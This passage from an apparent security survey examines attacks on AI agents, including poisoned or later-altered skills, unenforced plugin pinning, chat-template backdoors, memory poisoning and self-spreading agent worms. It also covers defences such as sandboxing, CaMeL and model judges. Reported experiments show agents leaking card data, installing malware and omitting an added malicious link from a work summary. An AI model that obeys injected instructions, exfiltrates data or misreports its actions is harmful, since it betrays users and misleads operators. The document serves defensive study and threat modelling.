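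The skill's stated purpose was to design a web page for the user's brand with a real Google design tool. Its instructions told the agent to consult the tool's online documentation first, treat it as authoritative, and install anything missing without bothering the user. Hoppe points out that an honest author might write the same instructions for a new and changing tool. The only problem was that the documentation's address belonged to AIR instead of Google.

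The scanners found nothing because the skill contained nothing harmful. AIR then changed the page the skill linked to. Agents that followed the instructions received the new content, which users had in effect approved when they installed the skill. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that the scanners included ones from Cisco and NVIDIA, and that AIR promoted the skill with an Instagram advertisement. The payload only collected the user's email address.

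AIR, which sells security for agent add-ons, says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. The figure is the company's own count, but the method doesn't depend on it. Hoppe could still find the skill's file in a public repository three months later.

A link can also become dangerous even if the skill's author meant no harm. Authors often use made-up web addresses as placeholders in their examples, and somebody else may later register them. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security company Manifold Security found 349 skills citing placeholder addresses that now redirect some visitors to scams. These scams target people, but whoever controls such an address could also use it to give instructions to agents.

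A hash, the fix for Carlini and colleagues' image lists, would detect such changes. But documentation also changes for legitimate reasons, so a skill that accepted only the original page would soon stop working. A safer skill would include a copy of the documentation it needs, and its author would publish a new version for review when the documentation changed.

### When the skill itself changes

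TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign that Zenity Labs reported in August 2026. The attackers copied existing skills on skills.sh, a public registry run by Vercel, and gave the copies similar names. The copies were harmless at first, but after many people had downloaded them, the attackers added instructions to collect passwords and access keys and send them to an outside server.

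One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. That figure counts downloads, not victims, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI 'skills' turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. One person may install a skill many times, and some people may have removed it before it turned malicious. Zenity could not say how many people lost data.

Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity had identified, but copies stay on users' computers until somebody deletes them. Removing a skill from a marketplace protects only people who haven't installed it yet, unlike removing a poisoned page from a search index.

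Zenity Labs (2026) released a free scanning service alongside its findings. The service runs each skill in a contained environment and monitors its behaviour, which can reveal actions that aren't obvious from the text, including downloads from linked pages. But it would presumably have found nothing in these skills while they were still clean, so a marketplace would have to rescan skills after every update, and regularly rescan those that rely on outside links.

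### When the agent installs a different version

The usual protection against later changes is pinning. A marketplace reviews one version of an add-on and records its hash, and agents should install only that version. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported that four major coding agents didn't enforce pinning for plugins, which are add-ons that can contain skills and other code. The agents requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would still report a normal installation.

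The victim didn't have to do anything unusual, and a careful review didn't help, because the agent might install code the reviewer had never seen. Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed Claude Code and Codex by 21 September. Microsoft had not yet fixed GitHub Copilot, and Google did not plan to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the program. The simple remedy is for the agent to compare what it has downloaded with the pin and stop if they differ.

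AIR runs its own marketplace and says customers there were not affected, so it has a commercial interest in the story. But the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI support its account of the flaw. AIR also reports that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through takeovers of their repositories, and says this affected 134,000 agents. Effective pinning would protect users from this kind of takeover, as long as the reviewed version was clean and nobody approved the attacker's update.

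Working pins would not have stopped AIR's demonstration skill, because its file never changed and its hash would have matched every time. A review therefore covers only the content the reviewer saw. For anything the agent fetches later, the user is trusting whoever controls the source at that moment.

### A backdoor in the chat template

A downloaded model can also contain poisoned instructions. GGUF, a common format for models that people run on their own computers, stores the chat template in the same file as the weights. The template is a program that runs whenever the model receives a prompt. Fogel and colleagues, some of whom work for the company Pillar Security, showed that adding fewer than ten lines to the template can create a backdoor without changing the weights.

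Let *T*(*m*) be the prompt that the original template builds from a conversation *m*, let *t* be the trigger and let *p* be the attacker's instructions. The altered template produces

*T*′(*m*) = *p* followed by *T*(*m*), if the latest user message contains *t*,

*T*′(*m*) = *T*(*m*), otherwise.

This has the same form as the backdoor defined earlier, except that an ordinary program detects the trigger. When the trigger is present, the modified template inserts the attacker's text as a system instruction before the developer's own. Otherwise, it produces exactly the same prompt as the original template, so testing without the trigger can't reveal the difference.

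The tests covered 18 models from seven families. One payload instructed the model to give plausible but wrong answers, and it reduced average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%. Another, meant to make the model include the attacker's web address, succeeded about 90% of the time when the address was visible and 81% when it was hidden in the formatting. Without the trigger, accuracy hardly changed and the address never appeared. The results were similar in all four programs used to run the models.

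In two demonstrations, agents acted on the attacker's text. In the first, the ordinary wording of a checkout page triggered the attack. In all four trials, the shopping agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. In the second, a user asked a coding agent to get a web application ready for release. The agent added a link to the attacker's script and didn't mention the link in its summary of the work.

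Fogel and colleagues also ran 3,868 tests on two agent benchmarks. On AgentDojo, which covers tasks such as banking and travel, the attack succeeded 68.9% of the time with GPT-OSS-20B, 60.9% with Mistral-8B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate was at most 0.8%. When Qwen reasoned before acting, it often concentrated on the user's task, which might be real resistance to the attack. In other cases it ran out of space before it had finished and simply failed to act.

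Defences against prompt injection did little to stop the attack, because they look for suspicious text in what the agent reads, and the attack's text arrives as a system instruction. On the second benchmark, one defence cut the attack's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

### Where the prompt stage ends

The attacker in this case supplies models, but the payload is in the template, so the defences described for backdoored models would mostly miss it. Comparing the weights would find no changes, and clean fine-tuning would leave the template as it was. The payload works like a poisoned system prompt, and replacing the template removes it completely.

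Dividing attacks into a model stage and a prompt stage helps identify who can tamper with an agent, but it can mislead a buyer about where to look. The chat template belongs to both stages because it comes from the model's supplier but changes the prompt. An operator who logs only the messages between user and agent would miss any text an attacker had added through the template. To see that text, the operator would have to log the finished prompt, after the template has run.

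This backdoor is also easier to find than one in the weights, because anyone can read the template. Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing the template with the version the model's original developer published. But this comparison also flags legitimate changes, which are common because companies add their own instructions and safety rules. A scanner could instead look for suspicious combinations, such as a check for certain words in the user's message followed by a new system instruction. This would have caught both files used in the paper's agent demonstrations, but an attacker who expected it could disguise the code.

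Hugging Face's security scans raised no warning about the altered files that the researchers uploaded. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, but neither company had committed to a fix when the findings were published. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files, but these contained only 3,130 distinct templates. People may be able to review all of these by hand, and Hugging Face could then hold back any file whose template nobody had approved.

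## How a compromise spreads from one stage to another

An attacker's text can end up far from where the attacker first put it. A web page may become training data, and an agent may copy a line from a bug report into its own instruction file. How much harm this can do depends on the compromise's persistence (how long it lasts if nobody deliberately removes it) and its reach (the number of deployed agents it affects).

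Reach and persistence are easy to confuse because a backdoor in a popular model's weights has both. But a false record in one user's private memory can last for months and affect only one agent, while a hostile comment on a popular page can affect thousands of agents for a few minutes each. Multiplying the number of agents by the duration would hide this difference. Ten thousand agents compromised for ten minutes each add up to 69 days, about the same as one agent compromised for ten weeks. The operators have 10,000 sessions to check in the first case and one bad record to find in the second.

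| Stage | Who can write to it | Persistence | Reach | Trigger needed? | What repair takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training data | Anyone who can publish on the web | The life of the model and its descendants | Every agent built on the model | No, but one hides the rule | Retraining, or further training aimed at the rule |
| Fine-tuning traces | Trace vendors, dataset contributors, owners of sites the teacher visits | The life of the fine-tuned model | Every agent that uses it | No, but one hides the rule | Removing the traces and fine-tuning again |
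| Downloaded checkpoint | The supplier, or anyone with access to the stored file | Until the buyer replaces it | Everyone who downloaded it | No, but one hides the rule | A trusted copy of the weights and template |
| Retrieval collection | Contributors, or anyone if it covers the web | Until someone removes the document | Agents that receive a related request | No | Deleting the document and updating the index |
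| Agent memory | Users, and authors of anything the agent saves | Until someone deletes the record | One user, or all who share the memory | No | Deleting the record and anything derived from it |
| Skills, tool descriptions, instruction files | Authors, hosts, project contributors | Until the user removes them | Everyone who installed or opened them | No | Removal from every machine |
| Page read live | The page's owner or commenters | Usually one session | Agents that open the page | No | Ending the session |

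These repairs stop the problem from recurring, but they don't reverse what an agent has already done. If an agent reads a hostile page once and installs a program, the program is still there after the session ends.

### One web page, four routes

Suppose an attacker publishes a page that looks like a setup guide for a common database. The page recommends a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program.

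The page may enter a pre-training corpus if a crawler visits it and the developer's filters keep it. The rule would then have to survive all later training, and an agent would have to receive a request that activates it. One page would almost certainly not be enough, since Hu and colleagues' download command rarely appeared even with 2,500 poisoned documents, so the attacker would need many versions of the guide. The model's developer would see, at most, an ordinary guide among billions of pages. Perhaps a year later, a company running the finished agent would see an unexpected command that nothing in the prompt recommended.

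A teacher agent may also open the page while collecting traces, which is the environment poisoning described earlier. This attack works only if the teacher follows the guide's advice, the resulting traces pass the quality checks, and the student is trained on enough of them. One page could produce enough traces, because the teacher may visit it during many different tasks. The developer has a record of the page and the command together, but would have to notice one odd step among tens of thousands. The student's operator would see the agent run the command after reading similar text, possibly on a site unconnected to the attacker.

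When a company indexes the page for retrieval, the attack works only if the page ranks among the few closest to a user's question and the model acts on it. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) found that 15 of 18 models installed and ran malware when a retrieved document contained instructions to do so. The attack can repeat whenever someone asks a similar question. An operator who logs retrieved documents would find the page in the logs, so this route is easier to investigate than the first two.

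Finally, an agent may read the page live during a user's task. The attack works only if the agent opens the page while the hostile text is still there and then follows that text. Such attacks are getting harder. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker to which the company's earlier models were highly vulnerable. OpenAI then used it in training, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injections, though the gain may differ for text on web pages. The operator would see the page and the command in the same session log. Reloading the page may not reveal the hostile text, because the attacker can change the page or show the hostile version only to agents.

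The page can reach an agent by all four routes at once. Taking it down stops live reading immediately, and stops retrieval once the company updates its index. But a model that has already trained on the page, or on traces of it, keeps whatever it learned.

### Between the parts of one agent

A compromise can also spread within a single task. *BackdoorAgent*, published in the Findings of ACL in July 2026, divides an agent into planning, memory and tool use. At step *t*, planning produces a plan *p*, memory returns stored text *m*, and a tool returns a result *o*. The program adds all three to the context *x* for the next step:

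*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ ∪ {*p*ₜ, *m*ₜ, *o*ₜ}.

A poisoned record can therefore change the next plan, which changes the next tool call. The researchers replaced one of the three parts with an attacked version, left the other two unchanged, and recorded every step. They ran seven published attacks on agents that answer questions, write code, use websites or drive. The table shows the average success rate for attacks on each part.

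| Models | Planning | Memory | Tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT | 43.6% | 78.0% | 60.3% |
| Gemini | 39.5% | 75.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen | 35.4% | 55.5% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek | 27.8% | 38.9% | 42.2% |
| Claude | 10.4% | 54.8% | 23.1% |

The 43.6% is the average success rate of one planning attack, BadChain, over two GPT models and three tasks. It measures how often an attack that began in planning achieved its final goal, not how many steps the trigger lasted or which other parts of the agent it passed through. The paper's summary calls the GPT figures "trigger persistence," which is therefore misleading.

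The rows also differ in which attacks they include. The DeepSeek planning average includes a second, weaker attack that was not tested on the GPT models. Without it, the average would be 41.7%, close to the GPT figure.

The averages leave out the website task, where results varied widely between models. No attack succeeded more than 8.9% of the time against GPT-4o-mini or 14.4% against a Qwen model. But BadChain succeeded 97.4% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, and four attacks exceeded 95% against Gemini 3 Flash.

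Differences in attack success between tasks are better evidence that a compromise spreads. On five open-weight models, BadChain succeeded 92% to 98% of the time in driving, but only 12% to 22% in question answering and coding. The researchers attribute this to errors building up in driving, where each bad decision changes the situation in which the agent makes the next one.

In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) followed individual malicious records across 310 cases and 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model. On average, the record stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases, and the agent recalled it during a later task in 76.1%. The agent acted on it in 53.7%, and the planned harm followed in 50.3%. The largest drop came between recalling the record and acting on it.

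When given a general request to repair their memory, without being told which record was bad, the agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of poisoned cases. They did so without losing useful memories in only 56.1% of poisoned cases. Results with the same memory system ranged from 21% to 93%, depending on the agent program and model.

### From one agent to another

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a "viral agent loop." Agent A reads the attacker's text *P* and, while following it, writes something, Δ, where agent B will later look. If Δ contains *P*, agent B can repeat the process:

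A reads *P* → A writes Δ, which contains *P* → B reads Δ.

A compromise can spread without a software flaw, because each agent uses tools it has permission to use. The paper is a survey with no experiments of its own. Its demonstrated example is Morris II, an earlier experiment in which an email assistant leaked information and forwarded the attacker's text in new messages. The survey only argues that agents could contaminate wikis and code repositories in the same way.

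Other experiments fill part of this gap. In *AgentWorm* (2026), a message gets an agent to change its own AGENTS.md instruction file, and the agent then passes the message to others in shared channels. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) extends this to different agent programs, using files to carry the attack. Trust between agents also helps a compromise spread. All 18 models that Lupinacci and colleagues tested ran the malicious command when another agent asked, including those that had refused it when it appeared in a document.

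*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested whether an attack could spread between assistants that never communicate. Each simulated person had an assistant with private memory, and only the files people exchanged connected the assistants. The researchers poisoned one file. For the attack to spread, an assistant that read the file had to save the attacker's goal, then write it into a new file during a later, unrelated task. Assistants tend to garble text when they copy it, so the main version of the attack also told them to send new files through the attacker's server, which restored the wording.

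| Model | Assistants that saved the goal | Runs in which the chain reached four assistants | Estimated chance of continuing at each hop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 71% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 98% |

The last column corrects for simulations that ended before the chain did. With 71% of chains surviving each hop, about half of those remaining die out every two hops.

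In larger simulations with 30 assistants, each assistant infected early passed the attack to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, enough for the number of infections to grow. One file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. An attack that persists can therefore reach more assistants, and resetting an assistant's memory doesn't end an outbreak while infected files are still circulating.

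The test conditions favoured the attacker because every assistant in a simulation ran the same model and the program saved memories without screening them. The researchers also tuned the attack to each model, which took 4,002 development jobs for Luna. They stopped developing the attack on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, so the Grok result doesn't show that the model is immune.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that spread was more limited when it depended on persuasion. In teams of six coding agents, harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A short warning in the system prompt stopped nearly all spread, though it might work less well against text that looks like a routine instruction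 about files.

Evidence from outside these experiments is thinner. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI found injections that agents copied into their own emails and files, though these had no impact outside simulated tool calls. Even without an attacker, agents sometimes write to public pages for other agents to read. *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (极客公园, 2026), a Chinese article based on Reuters reporting, describes more than 15,000 agent edits to a German programmers' wiki.

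### From a running agent back into training

Text that an agent posts on the web can enter a later crawl, and code that it adds to a public repository can enter a later training set. Training on recordings of deployed agents is a more direct route, because a session in which an agent obeyed an attacker becomes training data for the next model.

Experiments support the individual steps by which a compromise spreads. Graf and colleagues estimated how often comments would pass a developer's filters, and Boisvert and colleagues trained student models on traces from a misled teacher model. No experiment described here followed a single attack from a working agent, through a public page, and into a later model's behaviour.

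A self-spreading attack could help complete this loop by producing the many copies that pre-training poison needs. But agents often reword what they copy, and in Graf and colleagues' rewriting test, rewording destroyed a rare trigger string far more often than it destroyed false claims. A plain false claim may therefore be more likely to complete the loop than a conventional backdoor.

### Finding the stage responsible

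The same harmful command could come from a poisoned corpus, a bad trace, a planted record or a skill, so an investigation can identify the wrong source. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) planted a document that looked like a compliance policy in a knowledge store shared by three agents. The agents then put customer or patient identifiers into reports that should have left them out. An existing log-analysis method attributed the fault to the model in all 64 cases tested. A company that accepted this result would retrain the model, leave the document in place and see the problem return.

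The result may partly reflect what such methods are designed to find. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as finding the earliest step in the log whose error caused the failure, and a document that someone uploaded months earlier isn't a step in that log.

Ahad and colleagues also argue formally that a badly trained model with clean memory could produce logs identical to those of a sound model with a poisoned record. Logs can still contain strong clues. In 59 of 65 cases, the agent's reasoning cited the planted document as its authority, so a person reading it could have followed the reference. Asking an agent where an instruction came from is less reliable because, as Dash and colleagues point out, models can't dependably identify the source of text when their context combines several sources.

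A better test repeats the task with and without the suspect document and compares the results:

effect = P(harm | document present) − P(harm | document absent).

Ahad and colleagues' version of this test identified the responsible document 87.5% of the time, with no false alarms. Tools such as *TracLLM* (2025) and *AttnTrace* (2025) can narrow the search by estimating which text in the context led to an output. In a test with three planted records and 50 retrieved texts, *AttnTrace* linked a health-records agent's harmful actions to the planted records with high precision and recall.

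Removing the document stops the harm whether it contained an injection or a backdoor trigger. To tell which it was, the investigator also has to run the task on a trusted model, keeping the document and everything else the same.

| When the harmful action appears | Most likely source |
| --- | --- |
| With the suspect text, on both models | The text itself |
| With the suspect text, only on the deployed model | A backdoor that the text triggers, or a model that is easier to mislead |
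| Without the text, only on the deployed model | The weights, perhaps with a trigger elsewhere in the prompt |
| Without the text, on both models | Another shared input, such as a memory, skill or tool description |

The chat template usually comes with the model, so the investigator should replace the template separately. In the second case, removing the instruction but keeping the rest of the text can help, because a trigger may still work without the instruction.

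Each comparison needs many runs. If a backdoor fires in 10% of runs, 29 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At the 1.8% rate that Hu and colleagues measured for their rare string, the same chance requires about 165 runs.

If the weights are responsible, investigators next need to find which training stage changed them. Testing earlier checkpoints helps, but a clean result for the base model doesn't rule out poisoning during pre-training, because some of Hu and colleagues' backdoors hardly appeared until after clean fine-tuning. A stronger test is to fine-tune a trusted base model on the suspect data and the suspect base model on trusted data, then check which resulting model shows the behaviour. This requires the base model and the fine-tuning data, which many buyers never receive.

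## Limiting what a compromised agent can do

A compromised agent usually does harm through its actions, such as running a command, sending data or changing a record, whichever part of it the attacker tampered with. A defender who controls these actions can limit the harm without finding the trigger or working out which stage the attacker reached. A company that downloads a model can't inspect its pre-training data, but it can decide whether the agent may connect to the internet. Pogorelec points out that even a Lazarus edit, which ordinary tests don't reveal, gives the attacker only the permissions the agent already has.

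This approach is well suited to blocking the download command and the data leak from earlier experiments, because both contact an outside server that the task doesn't require. For agents without open internet access, Boisvert and colleagues list other payloads, such as deleting data, changing permissions or emailing secrets through an approved account. An operator can restrict those actions too.

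### Payloads that look like normal work

Some payloads don't require the agent to do anything unusual. When a backdoor makes a coding assistant write flawed code, the assistant saves that code to a file, as it normally would. The harm comes later, when somebody runs the program, perhaps on a machine with different permissions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe how a hijacked agent could add a reference to a malicious package and leave the developer to install it when the program fails to build.

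Restrictions on the agent don't prevent harm from the code it writes, so the operator has to review that code and limit what the finished program can do. Those limits may contain a program that tries to send data out, but they don't stop an outsider from exploiting a program's weak encryption.

Biased recommendations are even harder to contain. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a shopping assistant that only summarises product reviews and has no tools. A hidden instruction in one review could make it promote a toaster, and the harm would occur when the customer bought it. They suggest processing each review separately and keeping only ratings in fixed categories, such as "easy to use", so that a review can affect only the product it describes. This limits the effect of a poisoned review but wouldn't correct a model that learned to favour a brand in training. Controls on an agent's actions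 therefore protect against harmful commands, leaks and altered records much better than against bad advice.

### What ordinary security measures stop

After the Lazarus research, Microsoft recommended four familiar measures: minimal permissions, isolated execution, restricted outbound traffic and human approval of high-impact steps.

Minimal permissions, or least privilege, means giving the agent only the access its task requires. For example, the standard file-search command on many systems can also run programs on the files it finds, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would replace it with a tool that can only search. A shop agent needs access to the current customer's orders, but not a tool that can send data to any address. The leak in Boisvert and colleagues' shop experiment relied on such a tool. Least privilege can't remove access that the job requires, so an agent that issues refunds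 can still issue wrong ones.

Isolated execution confines the agent's commands to a sandbox, an environment with access to only some files and servers. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox must restrict both. Otherwise, a compromised agent could use an open network to send out any secret it can read, or use open access to files to escape the sandbox and then reach the network.

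The boundary may also cover less than a user expects. According to Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but the assistant's own file tools and any Model Context Protocol servers run outside it. Running the whole assistant in a container or virtual machine brings these inside the boundary, though the assistant can still alter any project it has permission to edit.

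Outbound restrictions let the agent connect only to approved servers. They would block the download command unless the attacker had put the program on an approved server. But any permitted connection can carry stolen data. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs after failures of this kind.

Human confirmation is the weakest of the four if the agent asks too often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also ran a test with 1,053 paid participants, in which a dangerous command replaced a routine request partway through a coding session. Participants caught the command 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more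 earlier requests. Sandboxing helps because commands that stay inside the boundary need no approval. In Anthropic's internal use, it reduced the number of requests by 84%.

What the person approves also matters. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that asks Alice to approve a reply to an email. If her approval permits the next use of the sending tool, an instruction hidden in the email can make the assistant send out her private data first. The program then blocks her real reply because the approval has been used. If she approves the exact message, the assistant can send only that message.

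### Keeping untrusted text out of decisions

Permissions limit which actions an agent can take, but an attacker can still choose among the permitted ones. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to cause any consequential action. They describe six designs that achieve this to different degrees but make the agent less flexible.

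In plan-then-execute, one of the six, the agent commits to a list of steps before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can change the email's contents.

The dual-LLM design, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, splits the work between two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never receives untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass on without reading their contents.

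CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, turns this design into a working system. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it operates:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the quarantined model when it needs to extract something from untrusted text.
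3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, it checks those labels against security rules and allows or blocks the call.

The program fixes the order of steps, and the labels protect the data that passes through those steps. For instance, a rule could stop the agent from emailing a private document to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

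*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections on the AgentDojo benchmark while completing a comparable share of tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) later applied CaMeL to teams of agents doing multi-step professional tasks and found a larger drop in task success. The drop averaged 21.6 percentage points across five models and 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

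They also found that an attack can succeed when one agent passes a request to another, even if both run CaMeL correctly. In one test, an agent summarised job applications from a database that contained an injection, then pasted the summary into its request to a second agent, which was supposed to post it on Slack. The second agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. The researchers' fix sends instructions and data through separate channels.

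| Protection | Average attack success rate over five models |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with separate channels | 0.0% |

Two older models account for most of the first figure. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so this benchmark can't measure how much protection CaMeL adds for that model. CaMeL's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the model recognising attacks, including those that aren't in any benchmark.

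An attacker can also work within the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner has to write branches in advance for anything that might appear, such as a cookie notice to close. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could then make the agent click through to the attacker's site without departing from its plan. The adapted design kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models without it.

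Dongol gives computer-checked proofs of what such protection can guarantee. He compares the real agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker can learn no more about the user's data from it than from the imaginary agent. Dongol proves that this holds if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the program permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use.

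The proof assumes that each injection causes a single tool call, that when the model follows the injection doesn't depend on the user's secrets, and that the attacker can't see when each step happens. If the program withdraws a tool only after the email has arrived, the agent may follow the email's instructions before it loses the tool. An agent that loses its email tool this way also can't reply to what it has just read.

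### When the planner has the backdoor

All these designs assume that the planning model is sound. Foerster and colleagues state that their attacker can't access or modify the planner, and Dongol leaves the planner's correctness out of scope. The assumption is reasonable for prompt injection but fails for a backdoor in the planner's weights.

Suppose a company builds a CaMeL agent on a model with the company-path backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted. An employee asks it to set up a project in a folder whose path contains the company's name. The request is trusted, so it goes directly to the privileged model, which writes a program that includes the attacker's download command. The interpreter runs the program. The design has worked as intended, because no untrusted text influenced the plan. Dongol's comparison would not reveal the attack either, because the imaginary agent follows the same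 malicious plan.

The labels may not help, because they record where data came from. In CaMeLoT, text that the planner writes directly into its program counts as trusted, and that would include the attacker's address. A rule about the action itself, such as a ban on running downloaded programs, could still help, but only if it covers the payload. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan against such rules before any tool runs, and they note that CaMeL's rules can block some unsafe actions even when the plan is corrupt.

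The designs do protect against some backdoors, depending on where the trigger appears. If the trigger is a rare string on a web page, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model has no tools. It could return false information but couldn't run a command. But skills and tool descriptions usually count as trusted, so a trigger in either could reach the planner.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots, assumes the opposite, that the attacker controls the planner completely. A separate gate checks whether the operator authorised each proposed action, and the attacker can neither alter the gate nor obtain the operator's signing key. This covers a backdoored planner, but it requires a precise statement of what the operator wants. Such a statement is probably easier to write for a delivery robot than for a coding assistant with an open-ended request.

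### Models as judges of actions

Fixed rules can't cover every case, so an operator might have another model review what the agent does. Boisvert and colleagues first tried two ready-made guard tools, LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian, on agents with a backdoor that worked every time without a guard. The attack still succeeded 94% and 95% of the time on web tasks, and every time in the shop.

They then tested three general models as judges, listed here from smallest to largest.

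| Judge | Web: attacks caught | Web: false alarms | Tool use: attacks caught | Tool use: false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 nano | 89.1% | 0% | 87.5% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5 | 29.1% | 0% | 23.1% | 34.3% |

Larger judges weren't reliably better. GPT-5 mini was perfect on web tasks, but on tool use it flagged most harmless cases and missed every attack.

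Boisvert and colleagues attribute the difference between the settings to context. A call that sends data out looks normal on its own, so a judge also needs to see the request and the earlier steps, as it does when screening traces. The judges' instructions may also explain part of the gap, because only the web judges were told to look for attempts to send data out. The tool-use percentages match fractions such as 35 out of 59, so they probably come from only a few dozen cases.

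A judge can have a backdoor too. If it runs on the same compromised model as the agent, one attacker may control both. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes reducing this risk by using models from several suppliers.

### One attack in 10,000 tasks

Even a fairly accurate judge can be impractical when attacks are rare. Let *r* be the share of tasks under attack, *d* the share of attacks the judge catches and *f* the share of harmless tasks it flags. The chance that an alarm is real is

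*r* *d* / (*r* *d* + (1 − *r*) *f*).

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks and one is under attack. With GPT-5 nano's tool-use results, the judge has an 87.5% chance of catching the attack, but it also flags

9,999 × 0.593 ≈ 5,930 harmless tasks.

Only about one alarm in 6,800 is real. Nobody could investigate them all, and people who tried would soon approve everything out of habit.

The web result looks much better, but it is uncertain because the benchmark has only 165 tasks. Finding no false alarms in 165 harmless tasks is compatible with an actual false alarm rate as high as 1.8%. At that rate, the judge would raise 180 false alarms for each attack. For half of all alarms to be real, the judge could flag no more than about one harmless task in 11,000. Confirming a rate that low would take more than 30,000 harmless tasks without a false alarm.

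Anthropic's auto mode is a deployed system that checks an agent's actions in place of the user. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that it wrongly flagged 0.4% of real traffic and missed 17% of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user authorised. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* gives the sample sizes as 10,000 requests and 52 overeager actions, so the miss rate is quite uncertain. The miss rate also doesn't cover backdoors.

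The 0.4% applies to single actions, and a task may contain many. If a task has 50 checked actions and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.996⁵⁰ ≈ 18%,

or about 1,800 of the 10,000 tasks. This may be tolerable if the agent can simply try another approach, but not if each alarm stops work until a person responds.

Ordinary restrictions can make a judge more useful by reducing what it has to check. Suppose the operator lets the agent contact familiar servers freely and calls the judge only when a task would send data somewhere new. If 1% of harmless tasks do this, the judge checks about 100 of them along with the attack. With the same tool-use error rates, it raises about 59 false alarms instead of 5,930, and one alarm in 69 is real. The error rate might be higher on these tasks, since they look more like attacks. The judge would also miss any leak through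 a familiar server.

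## How sourcing decisions change exposure

An operator's choice of whose components to use in an agent determines who could have tampered with it and how much of their work the operator can check. The operator can rent a closed model that runs on the supplier's computers, use an open-weight model unchanged, fine-tune an open-weight model, or train a model from scratch.

In the table, "control" means the operator decides what goes in, "inspect" means they can examine a part someone else made, and "trust" means they can do neither.

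| Part of the agent | Rented closed model | Open-weight, unchanged | Open-weight, fine-tuned | Trained from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training data | Trust | Trust, unless published | Trust, unless published | Control |
| Fine-tuning data | Trust | Trust, unless published | Control only what they add | Control |
| Weights | Trust | Inspect | Inspect and change | Control |
| Chat template | Trust | Inspect and replace | Inspect and replace | Control |
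| Documents, memory, skills | Control | Control | Control | Control |
| Tools and permissions | Control | Control | Control | Control |

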